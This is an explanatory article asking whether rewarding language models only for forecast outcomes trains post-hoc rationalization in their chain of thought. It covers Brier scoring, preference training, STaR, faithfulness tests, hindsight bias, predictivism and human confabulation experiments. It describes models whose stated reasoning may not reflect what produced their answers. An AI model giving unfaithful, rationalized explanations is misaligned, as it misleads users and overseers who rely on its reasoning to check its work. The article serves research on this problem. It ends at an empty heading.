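# Does rewarding explanations that fit the outcome train post-hoc rationalization?

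## What is rewarded, and what counts as rationalization

Large language models often write out some reasoning before they answer. This text, called stated reasoning or chain of thought, is presented as the steps that lead to the answer. Developers commonly train models by checking their answers against what turned out to be right and rewarding the responses that did well. A post-hoc rationalization is an explanation built to support a conclusion that something else had already determined, but presented as the way the model reached it. Researchers disagree about how much this training produces such rationalizations.

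In an invented example, a developer gives a model recent news and asks it twice whether a country's central bank will cut interest rates at its meeting next month. In one response, the model writes that inflation has fallen for three months but officials still sound cautious, and it gives a probability of 55%. In the other, it writes that inflation is falling and that this bank tends to act before its neighbours, and it gives 80%. A month later the bank cuts rates, mainly because a large lender collapsed the week before the meeting. Neither response mentioned the lender. The training program marks the 80% response as better because 80 is closer to 100 than 55 is, and adjusts the model to write more like it. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) applied this procedure to 9,427 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet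 on events.

The outcome supported only the number the model gave, but training also reinforced the reasoning before it, including a claim about the bank's habits that may be false and had nothing to do with the cut. Over thousands of questions, such accidents might average out, leaving reasoning that does tend to lead to good forecasts. Or the model might learn the kind of story that happens to accompany confident, lucky numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that reward based on a single outcome can induce "outcome-rationalizing reasoning", but does not test this.

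### How training changes what a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses and the program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely.

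An outcome reward is computed only by comparing the final answer or forecast with what turned out to be right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines it as a reward of zero at every token except the last, which receives one score for the entire response. The main alternative scores each reasoning step. On a mathematics problem, the outcome reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Forecasts need a finer scale, and the Brier score is a common choice.

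The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. After the rate cut, the 55% forecast scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 and the 80% forecast scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. If the bank had left rates alone, they would have scored 0.3025 and 0.64. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives this as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

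The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of a cut is q and the forecast is p. The score to expect, averaged over what might happen, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so the best policy is to report the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. If the chance of a cut was 55%, a forecast of 55% has an expected score of 0.2475 and one of 80% has 0.31. The 80% forecast was then worse in expectation, even though it scored better when the cut happened.

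In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues use the negative Brier score as the reward. In one variant, the model writes four responses to each question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If the four forecasts on the rate cut are 35%, 55%, 70% and 80%, the rewards are −0.4225, −0.2025, −0.09 and −0.04, which average about −0.189. The rewards for the 80% and 70% responses are 0.149 and 0.099 above average, so both responses become more likely. The reward for the 35% response is 0.234 below average, so that response becomes less likely. The reward for the 55% response is only 0.014 below average, so its probability barely changes.

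These adjustments affect every token of a response. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) states this about its forecasting system, which receives feedback only at the final step. Training therefore changes the reasoning even though nobody scores it.

A preference signal is a judgement that one response is better than another, used in training to make the preferred kind more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that takes a fixed collection of preference pairs and raises the probability of each preferred response relative to its rival, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The model writes no fresh responses during training. People usually supply the judgements, but in the Polymarket training they came from the outcome. If an event did not happen, a response ending in 4% was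 preferred to one ending in 8%, and it would have been preferred to one ending in 90% in the same way. The pair records only which response came closer to the outcome, whereas a reward based on the Brier score also reflects how close each response came.

### Rationalization, lying and error

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that a car needs a new alternator because the headlights are dim and the engine whines. The mechanic had actually decided this as soon as the car arrived, because the last three cars of that make had needed one, and looked for symptoms afterwards. The explanation is a post-hoc rationalization. The mechanic may well believe it, in which case it is also confabulation, the psychologists' term for a false account of one's own reasons or memories given without intent to deceive.

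A mechanic who knows the alternator is fine but says it is dead to get the fee is lying. A mechanic who misreads the voltmeter and concludes that the alternator is dead has made an honest error. The reading was wrong, but it led to the conclusion, and the mechanic reports it as the reason.

Motivated reasoning, which means steering the reasoning towards a wanted conclusion by favouring whatever supports it, is closer to rationalization. Here the mechanic hopes for a big repair, gives the dim headlights a lot of weight and doesn't test the battery. The evidence still has some influence, since a perfect voltmeter reading would have changed the mechanic's conclusion. The less the evidence could have changed the conclusion, the closer the case is to rationalization, and there is probably no sharp line.

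An explanation is not a rationalization just because it is given after the fact. A mechanic who tests an alternator and writes down the reasons eight hours later has still given a true explanation.

Lying involves belief and intent, and motivated reasoning involves a wish. The definition of rationalization depends on what determined the answer, not on whether a language model has any of these, which is disputed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly uses "post-hoc reasoning" for any case where the answer was settled before the chain of thought began, and calls such an answer "pre-committed". This is slightly broader than rationalization as defined above, because the chain of thought could still accurately describe what settled the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for stated reasoning, separates post-hoc reasoning from "spurious" chains, whose steps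 look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. A spurious chain is faulty, but it need not be a justification for an answer already chosen.

### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness also differs from correctness, since the stated steps of a multiplication can be correct even if they did not produce the answer.

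Reasoning is faithful if it produced the model's answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and includes a note that the answer is 408. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408. If the model copied its answer from the note, and would have answered 418 if the note had 418 on it, the reasoning is correct but unfaithful. Now suppose there is no note, and the model writes that 17 × 4 is 58, adds this to 340 and answers 398. If that mistake produced the answer, so that changing 58 to 68 in the text would have led the model to answer 408, the reasoning is faithful even though it is wrong.

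An outcome reward gives the copied answer full credit and the worked answer none. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) points out that if the reward depends only on the answer, a correct answer earns the same credit even when the reasoning does not agree with it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be graded on a scale rather than treated as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since a reader who already understood the model would not need one. Readers' judgments measure plausibility instead. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as changing the note in the multiplication example and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language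 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A result from one test therefore does not automatically carry over to another.

### Four training arrangements

An explanation is answer-visible if its writer could see the correct answer while writing it, and answer-blind otherwise. Four training setups differ in whether the explanations are answer-visible and in what the training favours.

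| Arrangement | Can the writer see the correct answer? | What the training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Answer scoring | No | Responses whose final answer or forecast scores well |
| Outcome ranking | No | The response in each pair whose forecast came closer |
| Answer-visible imitation | Yes | The explanation itself, as a text to copy |
| Informed judging | Usually no | Reasoning that a judge who knows the outcome rates highly |

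*Future-as-Label* is a clear example of answer scoring. The model receives only news published up to a cutoff date. A second model, which training leaves unchanged, reads later news and determines what happened without seeing the forecasts. Only the probability goes to the scorer, which uses the logarithmic score. This rule is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. *AlphaBet* (2026), a more recent system for training forecasting agents, uses the negative Brier score and adds a reward for correct format.

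Keeping the outcome from the writer takes some care. Xu and colleagues describe two ways it can leak: the prompt may contain later information, or the model may have learned the outcome from its original training text. Repeating questions can also leak it, so in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues go through each question only once. On a second pass, the model would already have learned from the result.

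The interest-rate example uses outcome ranking. The model writes two responses without seeing the answer, and the developers use the outcome to choose the preferred one. If repeated attempts at a question all end in the same forecast, the developers drop the question because there is nothing to rank.

Answer-visible imitation goes back at least to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* first has the model attempt each question without seeing the answer, and keeps the reasoning that ends in a correct answer. When the model fails, *STaR* shows it the correct answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads there. In one example from the prompt, the question is where grapes go just before checkout, "grocery cart" is marked as correct, and the reasoning is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries at that point. *STaR* then deletes the hint and trains the model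 on the text as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step "rationalization" and don't mean it as a criticism.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, study the general practice of writing reasoning backwards from a known answer. In their account, the training texts come from P(R | Q, A), the distribution of reasoning R given both the question Q and the answer A, while the trained model will later have to work from P(R | Q), without the answer.

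*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to admit when they do not know, includes an example of informed judging. Its main reward depends only on the answer. In one variant, a language model judge also receives the question, the true answer and the reasoning. It scores the reasoning 1 if it supplies precise and relevant information for answering correctly and 0 if it does not, and the program adds half of that score to the outcome reward. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of the outcome for evaluation rather than training. Its agents draw a graph of the causes they expect to matter. A second graph is built after the event resolves, and a program checks how many of its five most important events appear in the first. A judge that knows the outcome is at risk of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once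 it is known to have happened.

Real systems mix these arrangements. STaR uses some attempts in which the model can see the answer and some in which it can't. The 2025 forecasting system that uses the negative Brier score also deducts reward when an explanation is missing and can add a bonus for a good one, so its reward depends partly on the text.

In all four arrangements the reasoning comes before the answer, but none of them guarantees that the reasoning influenced the answer. Researchers have to test that separately for each model and task by changing the reasoning text or the prompt, as with the note that read 418.

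## Why a story that fits the past may not predict

In the interest-rate example, the bank cut rates because a large lender collapsed, but training reinforced a claim about the bank's habits. People make a similar mistake when they trust a story to predict what will happen next because it fits what already happened. Psychologists have measured parts of this mistake. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a good fit is weaker evidence for an explanation that was built to fit.

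### The narrative fallacy and hindsight bias

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about uncertainty, introduced the term "narrative fallacy" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. The term describes people's difficulty in looking at a series of facts without imposing a causal explanation on them. Taleb argues that stories are easier to remember than unconnected facts but make the world look less random than it is.

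Hindsight bias is a mistake about how predictable an event was. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama won, the voter concluded that the chance in August had been at least 80%.

The narrative fallacy and hindsight bias can occur separately. An analyst might admit that the rate cut was a surprise, but explain it by the bank's supposed habit of moving early. This is the narrative fallacy without hindsight bias. A colleague shows only hindsight bias by insisting that a cut was always likely while offering no explanation for it.

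According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people manage to make sense of it. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can appreciate how many causes might lead to many different results, but people looking back concentrate on the one result that occurred and neglect the part that chance played in it.

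### Judging an event after learning how it ended

Research on hindsight bias began with experiments that psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, which was either the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta, or one of two psychotherapy cases. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added at the end that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. The added sentence was false for three of these groups.

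These are the average probabilities, in per cent, from the English-speaking students who read about the war, with 20 students in each group:

| Ending given to the readers | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate without a settlement | Stalemate with a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
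| Stalemate without a settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons between readers who knew an outcome and readers who did not. In all 24, the readers who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was the 23.4 points for a British victory.

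The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale, and they gave higher ratings to facts that suited the ending they had read. In a Hebrew version, readers who believed the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while readers who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The statement that the campaign was not glorious averaged 4.61 in the first group and 5.89 in the second.

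To find out whether people notice this effect, Fischhoff gave 80 other students a passage with an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than readers who did not know it. The ending also still affected their relevance ratings. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the outcome. Being told an outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of the effect, but allowed that some may notice it and be unable to undo it.

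Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues (2021), who found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations.

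Across the wider literature, hindsight bias appears real but often modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

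These experiments measured how people judge the past, so they don't show that hindsight bias makes people worse at predicting. Psychologists have long suspected that the bias makes people overconfident in later judgements. *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, a dissertation by Silverstein (2025), set out to test this, and Silverstein knew of no earlier empirical evidence for it.

### Added detail makes a story seem likelier

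Stories can also mislead people about events that have not happened yet. The probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

which can never be greater than P(A), because the second factor is at most 1. Each detail that someone adds to a story therefore leaves its probability the same or lowers it. People who judge the longer story to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

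In the best-known experiment on this, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

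To check whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman had other students rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. When the shorter statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still judged the longer one more probable. Training in statistics helped. On the rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the longer statement higher.

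Linda's feminism fits her character but doesn't explain why she would work in a bank. In other experiments, the added detail was a cause. One group of students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman by probability, including that he had killed one of his employees. A second group saw the same list, except that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second group ranked the killing as more probable, with an average rank of 2.90 against the first group's 3.17 (1 was the most probable). The man could have killed the employee for other reasons, so adding the motive can only lower the probability.

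Professional forecasters made the same error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their estimates averaged 0.14% (geometric mean). Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and their estimates averaged 0.47%. No forecaster saw both versions, so seeing one could not have changed how they read the other.

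Tversky and Kahneman propose that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion might make a suspension of relations quite likely, and that higher probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both happen. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.3%, and the chance of a suspension for any reason would be at least 0.3%.

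A motive can make an explanation more useful by giving an investigator something to check. But until someone finds independent evidence for the motive, it adds another way for the explanation to be wrong.

### When a perfect fit predicts nothing

Ten flips of a fair coin can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Suppose someone writes down one rule predicting each sequence and adds a guess about the eleventh flip to each rule. However the ten flips come out, exactly one rule will have predicted them all. That rule still has only a 50% chance of being right about the eleventh flip, the same as every rule that failed.

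Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has rigged the coin to follow one of the rules, with each rule equally likely. Before the flips, each rule has a 1 in 102,400 chance of being the real one. Afterwards, the survivor has a 1% chance. The flips rule out the other 1,023 rules but give no evidence about whether the coin is rigged, since one rule would have survived either way. The chance that the survivor is right about the eleventh flip is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%.

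Compare this with a person who names a single rule before the flips and has a 1% chance of knowing how the coin is rigged. If the person is only guessing, the chance of getting all ten flips right is 1 in 1,024. After ten correct predictions, the probability that the person knows is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91,

and the eleventh prediction has about a 96% chance of being right. This person's rule and the survivor of the 1,024 have identical records.

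Picking the most successful of many forecasts after the event can resemble picking the rule that survived a check against past data, even if none of the forecasters knew the outcome. How much we can learn from the winner's success depends on how many different forecasts there were and how plausible each was beforehand.

### Does it matter that someone built the theory to fit?

Philosophers of science say a theory accommodates evidence if its author built it to fit that evidence, and predicts evidence that the author did not use. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Eric Barnes's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied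 that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

Peter Lipton argues for predictivism on the grounds that scientists may fudge a theory to fit a result they already know. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the measurements but conflicted with other beliefs about matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Lipton's view, scientists are imperfect judges of whether their own repairs are coherent. Anyone who learns that a theory was made to fit a known result therefore has some reason to suspect a flaw that its author missed. A successful prediction does not raise this suspicion, because the author could not have adjusted the theory to fit a result that was not used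 to build it.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer who aims at the truth with more or less skill. If the theorist designed the theory to match the data, that explains the match, so the match is not evidence about the theorist's skill. If the theorist did not, a match is evidence that their way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. The second case applies to the person who named one coin rule in advance.

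Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober base their case on overfitting, which means following the accidental errors in a set of data so closely that predictions of new data suffer. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and usually misses most of the points on a graph. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points at different positions along the axis, including points that are wrong because of measurement error. Hitchcock and Sober use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated how well a family of curves will predict new data as

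log Pr(data given the best-fitting curve in the family) − k,

where k is how many adjustable numbers the family has. By this standard, the ten-number curve is better than the line only if it raises the first term by more than 8.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of two scientists who have the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers after seeing all of it. Someone who cannot examine the theories or the methods behind them has a reason to prefer Penny's, because her success is evidence that she did not overfit. Someone who can calculate and compare Akaike's score for both theories learns nothing more from knowing who saw which data beforehand. A close fit does not always harm prediction. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly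 and still does well on new data.

Opponents of predictivism say that only a theory's logical relation to the evidence and its other support matter. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason to believe it, which is why the theory seems stronger. If the theory was merely a guess, proposing it early adds no support. The coin example supports Keynes on this point. The rule that one person named in advance started with a 1% chance of being real, while each of the 1,024 rules started with about 0.001%. Once those probabilities are set, the order of events makes no further difference to the calculation.

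Some theories are also well supported by the evidence used to build them. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn that contains an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone who draws many tickets, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets black 30% of the time can conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, but they are still good evidence for it, because the person had only one number to set and already had good reason to think that the draws were random.

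John Worrall accepts that evidence can support a theory less if it was used to build that theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this depends on whether the theory needed the evidence to fix one of its adjustable parts. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the earth moves around the sun and passes other planets. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, needed extra circles adjusted to produce the effect, so the observation supported it less. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the order in which theory and evidence appeared affects how strongly the evidence confirms the theory.

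In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2021) argues that accommodation even has an advantage, because data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated if they came before the theory.

Much of the disagreement disappears if predictivists claim only that prediction is a useful sign of something else, such as the absence of fudging. White calls this weaker claim uncontroversial. He also defends a stronger one, arguing that even well-informed scientists cannot be certain how reliable their methods are and can learn more about that reliability from successful predictions. Keynes and Howson seem right about cases like the urn, where we can inspect everything relevant. But people often have to judge an explanation without knowing how many alternatives its author tried or how much the author adjusted it. Then it helps to know whether the author had already seen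 the outcome.

### Learning from an outcome

An outcome is evidence about what caused it, so it can be right to change an explanation after learning the outcome. Fischhoff accepts this, and imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing that they also won the fifth, the judge can reasonably raise the probability of a Gurkha victory in such wars. By simple counting, it rises from 50% (2 in 4) to 60% (3 in 5). The judge might also learn from the victory which facts about such wars matter.

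This possibility limits what the first experiment can show. Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, and students who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. By the same counting, one new result would justify that change if everything the students knew beforehand carried slightly less weight than the results of two earlier wars. That is not absurd for people who had probably never heard of the conflict. Each group moved towards the ending it had read, but people learning from a report they believed would do the same, so this does not settle the matter either.

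The second experiment is much harder to explain as learning, because Fischhoff asked what the students would have said without knowing the outcome, and nothing they learned from the outcome should affect that answer. Chen and colleagues replicated this experiment's result and Seda and colleagues did not, so their conflicting findings bear on the most important evidence in Fischhoff's paper.

Roese and Vohs argue that whether it is a mistake to rely on knowledge of an outcome depends on what people use it for. Suppose a new X-ray clearly shows a tumour that was invisible to the unaided eye on an earlier one. The patient's current doctor should use the new image to plan treatment, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that another doctor should have found the tumour in the earlier image. Outcome bias is a closely related error, in which people judge a decision by its result instead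 of by what could be known at the time.

A person can learn and show hindsight bias at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes 2023 work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true values. Afterwards they remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new objects. So misremembering an old belief doesn't prove that a person's present beliefs are worse.

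Even when people apply an outcome only to the future, they can learn the wrong lesson from it. How far an outcome should change belief in an explanation depends on how likely that explanation made it, compared with the alternatives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the central bank tends to act before its neighbours. If it does, a rate cut next month has an 80% chance, and if it does not, the chance is 55%. When the bank cuts rates, the probability that it has this habit rises to

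(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.59.

Suppose the analyst also learns about the collapsed lender, which was equally likely to fail whether or not the bank had the habit. If the collapse made a cut 98% likely in either case, the cut is no evidence about the habit, and the probability that the bank has the habit should stay at 50%. An analyst who still credits the habit with the cut because the two fit together commits the narrative fallacy. An analyst who uses the collapse to argue that a cut was already almost certain a month earlier shows hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that encouraging people to consider other causes of an outcome can reduce hindsight bias.

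## Confabulation in people

In medicine, confabulation refers specifically to false memories. It usually follows brain damage, for example from a burst aneurysm in an artery at the front of the brain. It is also typical of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine, usually in heavy drinkers. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might say he went to the office yesterday. Such stories are usually coherent and often draw on real memories, such as a day at the office years ago. Patients tend to be very confident in their stories, even when someone points out the mistake.

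Psychologists also use the word "confabulation" when healthy people give false reasons for what they did. These people may remember what they chose but be wrong about why. Some researchers extend the term to language models that misdescribe how they reached an answer. A researcher needs some independent knowledge of the real cause to show that a stated reason is false, so most experiments on confabulation control that cause.

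### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed on one side of a patient's view reaches only the opposite half. In most people the left half produces speech, so these patients usually cannot say what they saw if the picture reached only the right half.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients from the 1960s onwards. In the best-known test, he and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to pick matching pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to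 clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced his speech, had received no information about the snow, but he gave a reason for the shovel instead of saying he didn't know.

Few people have had this operation, so the test cannot show how often people with intact brains do the same.

### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often confabulate. They found their most famous result by accident, when they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

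In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the average frequency of the expected answer ("Tide" for this pair) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it.

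People also credited causes that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a passage about the baby's messy crib did not detectably change how much the scene moved readers, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with everyone else, rather than by remembering how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may be applying a general belief about why people enjoy parties. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider who knows only the bare facts should explain the behaviour about as well as the person does.

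Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect them. These are the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

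| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the outsiders, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

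### What critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who named Tide partly because of the word "ocean" might also be right that Tide's fame mattered more.

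Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain the data. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, concluded that the readers did have some access to their reasons, and recommended studying when people have such access rather than whether they do.

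*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) questions what the stocking experiment tested, arguing that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but a shopper who says the stockings' position had no influence has still given a false account of the choice.

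The timing of the questions also matters. Nisbett and Wilson asked theirs seconds or minutes after the event, and accepted that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them beforehand. Psychologists who later compared ways of collecting reports found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task when people described their thinking afterwards.

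### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

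People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately. Including everyone who later said they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Giving people unlimited time and faces that looked less alike did not raise immediate detection above 27%. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

Some of the reasons people gave must have been false, because they mentioned features found only in the face they had rejected. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice. For example, a person holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many more were too general to assign to either face.

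Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people routinely confabulate reasons for their real choices too. The similarity is weak evidence for this, since true and false explanations can sound alike. But it does show that a listener could not have identified the false ones by their confidence or detail.

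Detection varies a good deal with the task. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped samples of jam and tea in a similar way, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed at most half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Interviewing people about their choices can make a much larger difference. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen, and people then detected 80% of the swaps.

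*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) cites an eye-tracking experiment as evidence against the possibility that some people notice a swap but are too polite to mention it. People's pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when they reported a swap but not when they failed to report one.

### Do the reasons change the person who gives them?

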